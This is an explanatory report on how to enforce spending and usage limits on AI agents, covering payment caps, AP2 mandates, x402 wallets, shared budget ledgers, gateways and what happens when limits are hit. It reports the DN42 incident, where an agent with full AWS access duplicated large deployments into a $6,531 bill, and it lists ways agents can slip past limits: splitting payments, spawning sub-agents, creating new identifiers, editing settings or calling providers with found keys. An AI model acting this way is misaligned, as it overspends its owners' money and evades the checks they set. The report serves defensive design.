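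Both of those transfers were single large payments, so a cap on each payment would have stopped them, but it wouldn't stop a series of smaller ones. Under a $100 cap, an agent can make forty purchases of $95 and spend $3,800. If the request also has a $300 limit on total spending, the first three purchases bring the total to $285, and the software refuses the fourth because it would bring the total to $380.

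An agent may split a purchase without bad intent. If a payment service declines a $180 order because of a $100 cap, placing two $90 orders is an obvious way to complete the purchase.

A cap on each payment does the least to limit total spending when payments are tiny. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a study of agents that trade using cryptocurrency, points out that card fees make very small payments impractical. A fixed fee of 30 cents uses up nearly all of a 31-cent payment. Agents that pay a cent or less for each piece of data therefore use other systems, such as x402, a protocol for paying websites automatically. An agent that makes 10,000 payments of two cents spends $200, though no single payment comes near a $1 cap. If a faulty or dishonest website raised its price to just under $1, the same 10,000 payments would cost almost $10,000, and each would still be under the cap.

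### Splitting across sessions, agents and merchants

Spending can also spread across several requests, agents or shops, and each kind of split gets past a different limit.

| How the spending is split | Limit that misses it | Scope that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Several payments in one request | cap on each payment | request |
| Several requests in one conversation | request ceiling | session |
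| Several sessions | session ceiling | account, over a day or month |
| Several agents | separate ceiling for each agent | all agents acting for the same owner |
| Several merchants | cap on each merchant | all merchants together |
| Several cards or wallets | limit on each card or wallet | all payment methods together |

If an agent with a $300 ceiling starts two sub-agents and each gets its own $300, the three agents can spend $900 on one request. Similarly, a $300 cap on each merchant allows $3,000 across ten shops. Per-merchant caps limit how much one dishonest shop can take, but an overall cap is also needed. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget*, documentation from a payments company, lists both kinds of cap and warns that software that checks only the per-payee figures could schedule payments that exceed the agent's overall limit.

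An account ceiling usually covers a set period, so an agent can spend up to twice the ceiling in a short time around the boundary between periods. With a limit of $1,000 per calendar day, for example, it can spend $1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 two minutes later. A rolling limit prevents this by adding up spending over the previous 24 hours at each payment.

Changing a limit can also accidentally reset the running total of an agent's spending. At Dakota, operators used to raise a limit by cancelling the agent's spending authority and creating a new one, which silently gave the agent a full new budget. Dakota now carries past spending forward. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the operator raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left instead of $20,000.

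### The European precedent

European payment law already pairs a limit on each payment with a cumulative one. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets payment providers accept some small payments without strong customer authentication, an identity check that uses at least two independent factors, such as a card and a PIN. Under Article 16, a remote payment, such as an online purchase, qualifies if it is no more than €30 and the payer's previous remote payments since the last authentication total no more than €100. Article 11 sets the corresponding limits for contactless payments at €50 and €150.

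With only the €30 limit, a thief could make forty online payments and take €1,200 without facing a check. The €100 cumulative limit stops this much sooner, but the total can still exceed €100 because Article 16, read literally, counts only previous payments. After three payments of €30, the total is €90, so a fourth needs no check and brings it to €120. A cumulative limit for an agent should also count the payment under consideration.

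Both articles also let a provider limit the number of payments instead of the cumulative amount. For contactless payments, the limit is five. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that a provider applies either the number or the amount. A customer whose provider limits the number can therefore exceed €150 without authentication, since five contactless payments of €50 total €250.

The effect of a cumulative limit also depends on which payments are counted together. Article 11 refers to payments made with a payment instrument, while Article 16 refers to payments by the payer. Someone who submitted a question to the EBA argued for a separate counter for each device or token. With separate counters, a person who pays with a card, a phone and a watch could have three allowances of €150.

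These limits cap how much can leave the account before the customer has to authenticate again, which resets the counter. The same arrangement could work for an agent, but only if the agent can't complete the check itself. An agent that can read its owner's text messages might be able to enter the confirmation code and reset the counter.

### Limits in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a user authorise purchases by signing a mandate, a digital document that states what an agent may do. If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, they sign an open mandate that sets the conditions. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets as soon as they become available,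 for no more than $1,000.

AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of version 0.2 of the specification, defines three relevant limits:

- An amount range sets the maximum, and optionally the minimum, for each payment.
- A budget caps the total of all payments under one open mandate.
- Agent recurrence sets how often the agent may reuse the mandate and, optionally, how many times.

A mandate that allows up to $200 a month for twelve months lets the agent spend up to $2,400. Adding a total budget of $1,000 would stop it after five payments of $200. If the mandate instead allows payments on demand, with no budget and no maximum number of payments, the total is unlimited until the mandate expires.

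AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the credential provider, which supplies the user's payment details, to check these limits before it releases a payment credential. The card network also checks them if it is involved. Both must use deterministic code, so a persuasive message to a language model can't change the result.

The credential provider can check an amount range by reading the mandate, but enforcing a budget also requires a stored total of earlier payments. Some products don't keep one. Farigate, which sells software for verifying agents' actions, records AP2's budget and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce them. With Farigate, a $1,000 budget signed by the user has no effect unless another party in the payment chain adds up the payments.

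AP2 also tells agents not to present a further open mandate until they receive a rejection of the previous one. This rule is meant to stop an agent from using one mandate for several different purchases, but a faulty or hijacked agent may not follow it. A credential provider that records which mandates it has already accepted gives better protection.

The specification is inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in cents, and a sample mandate uses 20,000 for $200, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget definition names no unit, and its example is 1000.00. If one program writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. Developers should test both programs with a payment just over the limit.

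Little evidence exists on how these limits work in practice. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) used a purpose-built testbed because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. It found that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone manipulates the agent before authorisation. The shopping agent drafts the mandate, so a manipulated agent could propose a budget of $3,000 instead of $300, and the user would have to notice the difference before signing.

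### Card and wallet limits

The bank or company that issued a card can enforce the limit on it. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes card credentials that the issuer restricts to a particular merchant, amount and expiry, and checks before any money moves. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a credential of this kind. The issuer is also well placed to keep a cumulative total because it sees every payment on the card, but it can't see payments from another issuer's card or from a crypto wallet.

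In the x402 protocol, a website responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent's client software signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. A service called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. *Hardening x402* (2026) warns that an agent with no spending limit pays whatever price the website sets. It proposes that the client software limit spending per call and per day. These limits work only if the agent can't get around the client, for example by using the wallet's key directly.

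The blockchain enforces only what the wallet signs. According to You and colleagues, a signature in x402's usual mode fixes the recipient, the exact amount and the latest time for payment, and works only once. This strictly limits each payment, but nothing adds up the amounts signed. If the agent signs forty payments of $95 and the wallet holds $3,800, all forty can go through.

A wallet can instead grant an allowance, which lets a named spender draw money up to a set total. An allowance of ten tokens, for instance, permits two draws of five. The blockchain enforces this cumulative ceiling, but the spender can send the money to anyone, and a standard allowance doesn't expire. You et al. confirmed these differences in 31,800 trials on local copies of deployed contract code and of their own test versions.

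| Limit | What it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 amount range | each payment | credential provider, and card network if involved |
| AP2 budget | all payments under one open mandate | the same, if they keep a running total |
| AP2 agent recurrence | number and spacing of payments under one open mandate | the same, if they keep a record |
| Restricted card credential | payments with that credential | card issuer |
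| x402 signature | one payment | blockchain |
| Wallet allowance | all draws by one spender | blockchain |
| Limits in *Hardening x402* | each call and each day | the agent's client software |

None of these limits is built to apply per request or per session, because payment systems have no information about which payments belong to the same instruction. An operator can cap spending per request by creating a separate mandate, card credential or wallet for each one. The simplest way to set a $300 cap is to use a wallet that contains only $300. Lobstar Wilde could send $450,000 because its wallet held that much.

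### Authorisations, refunds and retries

Many payments happen in two stages, authorisation, which sets money aside for the merchant, and capture, when the merchant collects some or all of it. A ceiling that counts only captured money lets an agent authorise far more than its limit before the first capture. The software should count the full amount as soon as it is authorised and adjust the total after capture, as it does when it reserves and settles the cost of a model call.

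Let *P* be the money paid, *A* the money authorised but not yet collected, and *F* the future payments that the agent can no longer avoid. With a ceiling of *C*, the software should allow a new commitment of *x* only if

*P* + *A* + *F* + *x* ≤ *C*

This table follows a request with a $300 ceiling. The agent books a hotel, buys headphones and takes out a subscription.

| Event | Paid | Authorised | Future | Total |
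|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent authorises up to $200 for a hotel | $0 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Hotel collects $160 and releases the rest | $160 | $0 | $0 | $160 |
| Agent orders headphones for $95, but no reply arrives | $160 | $95 | $0 | $255 |
| Agent retries, and the shop confirms a single charge | $255 | $0 | $0 | $255 |
| Agent subscribes at $15 a month for at least three months | $270 | $0 | $30 | $300 |
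| Agent returns the headphones, and the shop promises a refund | $270 | $0 | $30 | $300 |
| Refund arrives, and the software restores the budget | $175 | $0 | $30 | $205 |

Signed x402 payments count as authorised spending. In a sample of 26,653 such signatures from one blockchain, You et al. found that anyone holding the signature could submit the payment in 98.7% of cases. The agent therefore can't assume that an unsubmitted payment won't go through. The software should keep counting the money as authorised until the payment goes through, the signature expires or the wallet cancels it.

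The retry in the fourth row is safe only if both attempts carry the same idempotency key, a label that identifies the purchase. When the shop receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of charging again. In a small test of *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay to use APIs, all ten repeated keys returned the same payment token. The software has to create and save the key before the first attempt. If it creates a new key for the retry, the shop will treat the retry as a second order. If the agent gives up on the first shop and orders from another, the ceiling still offers protection that the key can't, because the first $95 counts toward it until the software confirms whether that payment went through.

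Refunds need an explicit rule. AP2 requires the verifier to add each approved payment to the budget's total but has no rule for subtracting refunds. Never restoring the budget is the cautious choice, though it can leave a legitimate request short of money after a return. Software that does restore the budget should wait for the money to arrive. Suppose an agent has spent $285 and returns everything. If the budget is restored as soon as the shops promise refunds, the agent can spend another $285, and the owner is out $570 until the refunds arrive. Even with the wait, an agent could keep buying and returning goods without reaching the ceiling, paying postage or restocking fees each time. A separate limit on the number of purchases would stop that.

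### Several currencies

A budget in one currency doesn't limit spending in another. AP2's amount range accepts only payments in its own currency. AP2's budget also has a currency, but the rule for adding up payments doesn't cover payments in a different one. Giving the agent separate budgets of $300 and €300 would limit spending in each currency but allow a combined total well above $300.

The software can instead convert every payment to one currency and add a margin in case the exchange rate moves before the merchant collects the money. At a hypothetical rate of $1.10 to the euro and a 3% margin, an authorisation of €100 counts as $113.30. Once the charge appears on the account, the software replaces the estimate with the actual amount. A crypto token that few people trade needs a much larger margin, or a limit on the number of tokens spent, because its quoted price may be unreliable.

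### Subscriptions and other continuing charges

A subscription can cost far more than its first payment. If an agent takes out a plan at $25 a month with a twelve-month minimum, it commits the owner to $300 on the first day, and all of it should count toward the ceiling. If the owner can cancel at any time, it's reasonable to count one month plus any notice period, provided that someone or something will cancel the plan after the agent's request has ended, since the agent won't.

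Dakota also deducts an agent's scheduled payments from the remaining budget before they fall due. Otherwise, according to its documentation, an over-budget payment could look fine for days and then fail on its due date.

Some commitments, such as a rented cloud server that keeps charging after the request ends, have no fixed total. The operator can set a maximum only by limiting how long the server runs. A group of servers that costs $20 an hour and shuts down automatically after ten hours can cost at most $200. Under a $300 ceiling, the software would allow one such group and refuse a second. Without an automatic shutdown, the total has no limit, so the software should refuse even the first group.

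### The DN42 bill

An incident in May 2026 shows how quickly such commitments can multiply. An operator using the name JertLinc asked an agent to index DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by the DN42 participant Lan Tian (2026), is the main first-hand account. The agent first contacted the network on 9 May and said it had a deadline the following week because its AWS key would expire.

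InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the operator had given the agent full access to AWS. The agent selected five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, along with load balancers and other services, then applied its deployment template repeatedly, duplicating the whole setup. The operator learned of this about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. By community estimates, a $5-a-month server could have done the job. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes most of the bill to the repeated deployments, although the article mistakes Lan Tian for the operator.

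The bill averages $272 an hour over 24 hours. At that rate, the operator would have owed about $45,700 if the servers had run for a week. The key's expiry might not have helped, because a server that is already running doesn't need the key that created it.

A ceiling based on past charges would have reacted too late. AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ, so the recorded total could have stayed near zero while the agent created one copy after another. However, AWS logs the creation of a server within minutes, and software that checks each deployment before it starts doesn't need billing data. If such software had added up the most that each copy could cost, it would have refused the first deployment that took the sum over the ceiling.

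The possible total also has to include usage-based charges. The agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits a second, or 216 terabytes a day. At a hypothetical 5 cents per gigabyte of outgoing data, that traffic alone would cost $10,800 a day. The software could calculate a maximum only if the agent had both a traffic cap and a shutdown time.

AWS later reduced the bill by 71%, to $1,894. An operator can't rely on such a reduction, so the full charge should count toward the ceiling until the provider confirms one.

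## Where limits are enforced and how sub-agents share them

To enforce a limit, software has to count what an agent uses and be able to refuse the next call. An operator can put the counter in the prompt, the agent framework, a gateway or the billing account. Each option misses some usage or responds to it too late, so most operators need more than one.

### Four places for a counter

The easiest method is to write the limit into the prompt, for example by telling the agent to make no more than 20 searches. The model then has to count its own searches, and nothing blocks a 21st. The model may miscount, a summary of a long context may leave the instruction out, or text on a web page may persuade the model to ignore it. If the agent passes the instruction on to three sub-agents, each may make 20 searches of its own. Telling an agent how much budget remains can help it plan, but other software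 has to enforce the limit. Microsoft doesn't use models to enforce limits in TokenOps because it doesn't want an agent to decide whether to stop itself.

A framework counter is code in the program that runs the agent's loop. It can count turns, sub-agents and tool calls, including calls to local tools that never use the network. It misses loops in code outside its control, such as the bisheng wrapper that could call a model hundreds of times within one turn. If the framework keeps the total only in memory, a crash and restart will reset it to zero.

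A gateway counts every call that passes through it, whichever framework the agent uses. It doesn't count local tool calls, such as shell commands, or calls sent directly to a provider with a separate access key. If the gateway fails, all the agents behind it lose access to their models.

The provider's or bank's records include every charge, even those from a forgotten API key. But they don't show which request caused a charge, and they may arrive hours late. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, describes an organisation-wide cap at the payment provider as a "bullet-proof stop-loss" that requires no code. The main drawback is that a cap set too low stops everything at once. "Bullet-proof" is also too strong for services that bill after use, because declining a payment doesn't cancel the debt.

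Suppose a request leads to 60 model calls. The first agent makes 30 and a sub-agent in a separate process makes 20, all through a gateway. A tool makes the other 10 directly to the provider with its own key. Meanwhile, an unrelated request makes 40 calls through the same gateway, and both requests share a gateway key and a provider account.

| Counter | Calls counted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's framework | 30 | misses the sub-agent and the tool |
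| Gateway, counting by access key | 90 | misses the tool and includes the other request |
| Gateway, counting by request | 50 | misses the tool |
| Provider's account | 100 | includes the other request |

None of the counters shows the correct total of 60. To fix this, the operator has to remove the tool's key, route its calls through the gateway and label them as part of the same request.

### Inside or outside the agent

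AWS advises operators to put cost controls outside the agent's control loop. Its product applies budget rules at a gateway, which helps prevent a manipulated prompt from bypassing them. Microsoft objects that gateways have access only to isolated calls, especially when one request uses several keys, providers, processes or queues.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of testable security requirements, covers budgets in its chapter "Orchestration & Agentic Security". That chapter requires execution budgets, loop control and circuit breakers, according to Beard's article *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, from the consultancy LRQA. This groups budgets with the software that coordinates agents, but the grouping alone doesn't show where the budget counter should run.

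AWS recommends a counter that the agent can't bypass, and Microsoft recommends one that covers the whole request. A single counter can do both, so they disagree less than they appear to. AWS also recommends a limit for each task, which a gateway can enforce only if it can identify which calls belong to the task. AWS's guidance doesn't explain how it would do this. TokenOps enforces limits with ordinary code outside the model, but that code sits in the agent's own program, as a thin wrapper around the model client and tools.

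Whether that wrapper is safe enough depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only look up orders can't change the framework's code, even if someone manipulates its prompt. A coding agent with shell access might edit the settings, start another copy of itself, or find a key and call the provider directly. The wrapper wouldn't record that direct call. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) considers a worse case, in which an attacker has compromised the orchestration layer itself, and proposes a system that intercepts each action before it runs.

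Operators can combine the two approaches with either a trusted runtime or a gateway. A trusted runtime, like the Host in Chen and colleagues' design, starts the agents, holds the keys and passes on every call. Because it has access to the structure of the work, it can limit delegation depth and local tools as well as cost. A gateway receives the request's identifier with every call. It's easier to add to existing agents, but it covers only the calls that pass through it. With either design, the operator has to keep provider keys out of the agent's environment and block direct connections to providers so that calls can't bypass the runtime or gateway.

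A gateway that sets budgets only by key can still enforce a per-request limit if trusted software creates a temporary key for each request and all the agents working on that request use it. This stops working if the request also uses a second gateway, because that gateway would keep its own total.

InfoQ recommends a layered design in which the agent, the gateway and the execution environment each have too little authority to cause damage alone. For budgets, the framework could limit turns and depth, and the gateway could limit cost, with an account cap as a last resort.

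### Carrying one identifier through a request

Here is how one identifier, R17, could follow a request with a $2 ceiling:

1. When the instruction arrives, trusted software creates R17 and opens a $2 budget for it in a shared ledger, a record of what the request has spent and reserved.
2. The first agent makes a model call. Its software sends R17 with the call, and the gateway charges the cost to that budget. With LiteLLM, R17 would be the trace identifier.
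3. The agent delegates part of the job to a second agent through the A2A protocol. The message has A2A's own task and context identifiers, and R17 travels with them.
4. The second agent uses a research tool that makes model calls of its own. The tool also attaches R17.
5. Some of the work has to wait in a queue. The software saves R17 with the job, so the program that picks it up an hour later charges the same budget.

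A2A's identifiers aren't a good substitute for R17. If each delegated job becomes a new task, a counter based on the task identifier gives every job a new budget. A context can group several requests, so a counter based on the context identifier works more like a session ceiling. Because A2A has no budget field, the developers of both agents have to agree on how to pass on R17.

This can fail when another company runs the second agent, because that company may ignore R17 and pay for its model calls through its own account. The first operator can't count those calls but can limit what the company charges for the job.

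If a call has no identifier, the gateway can't match it to a budget and should refuse it. Charging the call to a general account would let the agent continue past its ceiling. An agent that can create identifiers gets a new budget with each one, so 50 identifiers with a $2 ceiling each allow $100 of spending. An agent that copies another request's identifier can use up that request's budget. A library can also renew the budget by accident if it generates a new trace identifier for each sub-agent or after each restart.

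The gateway therefore shouldn't rely on a label that the agent can write. Trusted software can issue each agent a credential tied to R17, and the gateway can look up the request from the credential. OWASP recommends similar protection for audit records. It advises storing the identifiers that link agents and sessions where the agent can't modify them.

An agent may also be able to start a new request legitimately, such as by scheduling a job for the next morning. The scheduler can attach R17 to that job or count the job's usage toward the same session. Otherwise, the agent could get a new budget every day by scheduling its own continuation.

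### One identifier, two budgets

Agents that share an identifier can still exceed their shared budget if each process keeps its own total. Microsoft found this problem in its tests of TokenOps, in which a research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent in another process. The two agents had the same identifier and a $2 budget, but each process kept its own counter in memory, starting from zero. Together they could spend $4 without either counter exceeding its limit, and the system had passed every test despite this bug.

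Microsoft fixed this by moving the total to a ledger that both agents read and update. When the summarising agent starts, the remaining budget already reflects what the research agent has spent. The software refuses the next call if its maximum possible cost exceeds the remaining budget.

This handover tests the ledger less thoroughly than parallel work would, because the research agent finishes before the other agent starts. Twenty sub-agents starting at once would be a better test, especially with TokenOps's default setting, which checks a local copy of the total.

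### Shared and divided budgets

Docker lets developers name a budget, and all the agents that list the name share it. Docker's reason is that if every agent had its own full allowance, starting more agents would multiply a request's budget. With five sub-agents per agent and four levels of delegation, for example, a $2 allowance for each of the 781 agents would permit $1,562 of spending.

This is a good argument against copying the budget but not against dividing it. An agent with $6 can give three sub-agents $2 each, and any of them can divide its share again, but the total stays at $6 however many agents there are.

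Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification for software that supervises agents, says that a sub-agent must not have more privileges than its parent. The same rule would be too weak for budgets, because a parent and child with $6 each could spend $12 between them. The software has to subtract the child's share from the parent's balance.

With a single shared budget, one stuck sub-agent can spend all $6 and leave nothing for the others. Equal shares prevent this but leave money unused when the jobs differ in size. If one sub-agent needs $2.50 and the other two need 50 cents each, the first runs out at $2 even though the whole job would cost only $3.50.

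A compromise is to guarantee each sub-agent a minimum and share the rest. With a total budget *T*, *n* sub-agents and a guaranteed amount *g* for each, the most that one of them can spend is

*T* − (*n* − 1)*g*

If each of the three sub-agents is guaranteed $1 and they share another $3, any one of them can spend up to $4. The $2.50 job can then finish, and a stuck sub-agent still leaves $1 for each of the others.

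| Arrangement for three sub-agents | Most they can spend together | Most one can spend | Left for the other two if one gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy of the $6 budget for each | $18 | $6 | $6 each |
| One shared budget of $6 | $6 | $6 | nothing |
| $2 each | $6 | $2 | $2 each |
| $1 guaranteed to each, $3 shared | $6 | $4 | $1 each |

The parent also needs money to combine the results, so the operator should set some aside before dividing the rest. When a sub-agent finishes, the software should return any unspent money to the parent.

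Docker lets an agent draw on several budgets at once, so a developer could combine an overall budget of $6 with a separate $3 limit for each sub-agent to stop any one of them from spending everything. However, exhausting any budget stops the whole run, so a sub-agent that reached its own limit would end the others' work too. To protect that work, the software must be able to stop one sub-agent and let the rest continue.

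### Updating a shared total

Two agents that update the same total at the same moment can corrupt it. Suppose the ceiling is $2, the ledger shows $1.40 and two agents are each about to make a 50-cent call. If both read $1.40, add 50 cents and save the result, the second update overwrites the first. The ledger then shows $1.90 when $2.40 has been spent, and later checks will use the wrong total.

An atomic operation prevents this because no other update can come between its steps. As with reservations, the operation must include the check against the ceiling; otherwise both calls still go ahead.

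| Method | Calls allowed | Ledger shows | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, add and save separately | 2 | $1.90 | $2.40 |
| Check first, then add atomically | 2 | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Check and add in one atomic operation | 1 | $1.90 | $1.90 |

One call may count towards several budgets, such as those for the sub-agent, the request, the session and the account. The software should reserve the cost in all of them or in none. If it reserves 50 cents in the first three and then finds too little left in the account budget, it has to release those reservations, or the three budgets will be 50 cents short even though nothing was spent. A database that holds all four budgets can update them in a single transaction, but this is harder when a gateway keeps one total and a bank keeps another.

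Each update should also include an idempotency key so that the ledger doesn't count the same usage twice if the software resends the update.

### When the counter is unavailable

If a gateway can't reach the ledger, it can either refuse new calls (fail closed) or allow them without checking the budget (fail open). Microsoft's draft specification requires software to fail closed whenever an enforcement check fails. Failing closed protects the budget, but a brief fault in the ledger then stops every agent that depends on it.

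Failing open keeps the agents working but removes the ceiling until the ledger recovers. If 200 agents each spend 50 cents a minute, a 20-minute fault allows $2,000 of unchecked spending. An attacker who could overload the ledger could also switch off the limits.

An operator can reduce both risks by giving each agent a small advance. The ledger subtracts, say, 50 cents from the request's budget, and trusted software running beside the agent counts down from that amount. If the ledger fails, the agent can spend the rest of its advance and then has to stop. The 200 agents can spend at most $100, all of which the ledger has already counted. Advances also save time because the software doesn't need to contact the ledger before every call.

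The drawback is that advances tie up money. Ten sub-agents with 50 cents each hold $5, which may be most of a request's budget. If one of them crashes, the ledger has no record of how much it spent, and should count the whole advance as spent until the provider's records show otherwise.

Purchases need a stricter rule than model calls, since one payment can be far larger than any reasonable advance. It is usually better to refuse all payments until the ledger recovers, because most purchases can wait.

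Recovery can also reset a limit. If the ledger loses its data and treats a missing total as zero, every request in progress gets its full budget back. The software should rebuild the totals from its log of calls before it allows new calls.

### A budget tracker that only warned

A product can track an agent's budget without enforcing it, which Oracle describes in a blog post on agent budgets as "only monitoring." Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) reviews the company's own Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of components for controlling agents. The April review, which covers version 1.1.0, found that `TokenBudgetTracker` counted tokens and issued warnings but never blocked anything. The tracker set a flag when an agent exceeded its budget, but no other code checked the flag.

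Two related components had a similar fault. The toolkit's rate limiter used a correct algorithm, but none of the adapters that connect the toolkit to agent frameworks called it. The component that limits simultaneous work wasn't connected to the usual checks before execution. The review found the same gap between detection and enforcement in six of the ten risk categories.

The toolkit did enforce some limits. It capped tool calls per session, at ten by default, and its tool gateway enforced a call budget for each agent. The toolkit also checked a time limit, 300 seconds by default, before an action started. An agent that used many tokens could stay within all three limits because none of them measures the size of a model call.

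The review is Microsoft's internal assessment of its own product, but it's fairly credible on this point because it reports faults and cites the relevant lines of code. It recommends connecting the tracker and the rate limiter to the main checks, with settings that make them block.

Microsoft's draft specification followed in May. Its fail-closed rule would forbid this kind of silent permission, but the tracker may not have changed to match. According to the draft, the reference implementation has a similar gap, since it can record that an agent is in quarantine but doesn't restrict what the agent does. Users of a later version of the toolkit can test the tracker by setting a budget of 1,000 tokens, giving the agent a job that needs more, and checking whether the software blocks the next call after the agent exceeds the budget.

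The specification's rate limits also apply to each agent separately. A standard agent may start 20 operations a second, with an initial burst of 40. By default, a session can include ten agents and last an hour, so ten standard agents could start

10 × (40 + 20 × 3,600) = 720,400

operations without any of them exceeding its limit.

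## What happens when a limit is reached

When an agent reaches a limit before finishing its work, the software can block one call, end the request, or let the agent continue under tighter conditions. Depending on the choice, the user may get an error, a usable answer, or an unrecorded purchase.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next call | one tool has run out and the agent can finish without it | the model may keep asking |
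| Stop the request | the agent is looping or may be under someone else's control | the user loses work in progress, and some actions may be half finished |
| Return a partial answer | part of the result is useful, as in research | the user may mistake it for a complete answer |
| Move to a cheaper model | the remaining steps are simple | a stuck agent can keep going for longer |
| Save the state and ask a person | the work is valuable or risky | the request has to wait, and people may approve extensions out of habit |

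The wording of a refusal affects what the model does next. A generic error looks like a temporary fault, so the model may try the call again. A message such as "No searches remain. Answer from the results you have" gives it an alternative to retrying.

### Steering and halting

Microsoft divides TokenOps's responses into two kinds, steering and halting. Steering changes the next call so that the request can continue, for example with a cheaper model or a shorter prompt. Halting stops the request and refuses all its later calls until an operator resumes it. TokenOps steers first because halting a legitimate request causes the kind of outage the operator wanted to prevent.

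With a $2 budget, its main cost rules would work like this:

1. At about 80% of the budget, or $1.60, TokenOps moves the agent to a cheaper model, trims the prompt and tells the agent to answer from what it has. It does this once per request.
2. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the maximum reply or halts the request.
3. At $2, it halts the request.

TokenOps also has rules that don't depend on the total. If an agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, TokenOps adds a correction to the prompt, then halts the request if the repetition continues. If a tool returns far too much text, TokenOps stores the text elsewhere and gives the model a reference to it.

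Microsoft tested the rules on a research agent whose search results it had deliberately garbled by cutting off text and hiding prices. The agent couldn't complete its task, so it kept searching. In the published log, TokenOps switched the model and then shortened the reply. Neither step ended the loop, and TokenOps halted the request when it reached the cap.

Switching models late in a request can also waste money, because the new model has to process the whole context from scratch. Suppose an agent on Claude Opus 5.5 has 40 cents left and 100,000 tokens of cached context, and each call adds 2,000 tokens of input and produces 500 of output. At Anthropic's prices, 40 cents would pay for nine more calls on Opus 5.5. If the agent switched to Sonnet 5.5, which costs half as much per token, the same money would pay for only seven, because the first call would cost 26 cents. Trimming the context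 before the switch reduces this cost, and switching earlier leaves more calls in which to recover it.

Microsoft reports that, across 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a request from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of requests that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. These are small tests of Microsoft's own product. Microsoft also acknowledges that a cost limit doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a request can finish within the cap and still return a wrong answer.

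### Partial answers

An agent that stops with an error loses everything it has found. The research agent described in *W&D* (Lin, Liew et al., 2026) avoids this. When it reaches its turn limit, the software sends a final message telling the model to answer with the information it has and make no more tool calls.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with different turn limits on 100 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. Without tools, the model answered eight correctly.

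| Turn limit | Correct answers, one tool call per turn | Correct answers, three tool calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 48 |
| 25 | 55 | 68 |
| 50 | 60 | 66 |
| 100 | 66 | 68 |
| 150 | 70 | 73 |

With a limit of ten turns and one tool call per turn, the average run lasted 9.7 turns. That average means at most 35 of the 100 runs finished early, so at least nine of the 44 correct answers came from runs that used all ten turns. If the software had returned an error at the limit, the user would not have received those answers. But 56 of the answers were wrong, and a forced answer can look as confident as one the agent had time to check, so the software should tell the user that the agent ran out of turns and list what it didn't get to.

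The final answer also costs money. With a 100,000-token context on Opus 5.5, a 1,000-token answer costs about four cents if the context is still cached, but 52 cents if the cache has expired. To guarantee an answer under a $2 ceiling, the software would have to stop tool calls at $1.48.

Partial results suit some jobs better than others. A comparison of three suppliers is useful even if the user asked for five. But if the agent has renamed only half the functions in a program, the program may not run, so it's usually better for the agent to restore the last working version and describe the unfinished changes.

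### Half-finished actions

Stopping a request is most dangerous between two actions that belong together. Suppose that an agent with a limit of 25 tool calls is buying a $180 printer for an office:

1. Call 24 confirms that the printer is in stock.
2. Call 25 pays for it, and the payment goes through.
3. Call 26 should record the order in the company's purchasing system, but the software refuses it and stops the request.

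The company has paid for a printer that isn't in its records. The next morning, an employee repeats the instruction. The agent checks the purchasing system, finds no order and pays another $180.

An idempotency key lets a shop recognise a repeated payment. It would fail here if it were based on the request's identifier, because the second instruction starts a new request. The software should base the key on the purchase instead, for example by using the number of the approved purchase order. It should also file its record of the order under the purchase number, so that running that step twice still leaves a single entry.

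After finding the gap, the software can either finish the job or reverse it. Finishing means recording the order, which makes sense if the office still wants the printer. Reversing requires a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one, in this case cancelling the order and requesting a refund. A compensating action doesn't restore the original state exactly. The refund may take days, the shop may keep a fee, and if the software repeats a refund request without a key, the shop might pay twice. Some actions can't really be reversed. For example, after emailing the wrong customer, the agent can only send an apology.

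The software also has to know whether the first action happened. Chen and colleagues set out rules for three cases, which their trusted Host applies by checking business records instead of asking the agent:

- If the records confirm that the action never happened, the agent may try it again with its original permissions.
- If the action succeeded, the Host keeps the result and doesn't allow the agent to repeat it.
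- If the outcome is unknown, the Host checks the records before any retry. If they don't settle the question, it forbids the retry.

It is better to avoid the gap by having the software treat payment and recording as one unit that needs two calls. In the example, only one call remained after the stock check, so the software would not have started the payment and the company would have lost nothing.

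Clean-up also needs its own allowance. A limit that blocks every call will block the call that cancels an order or shuts down a rented server, so charges can continue after the limit is reached. An operator can exempt a short list of clean-up actions and have ordinary code run them under a small, separate limit. The agent shouldn't choose which actions count as clean-up, or it could use the exemption to continue its work.

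### Extensions and automatic top-ups

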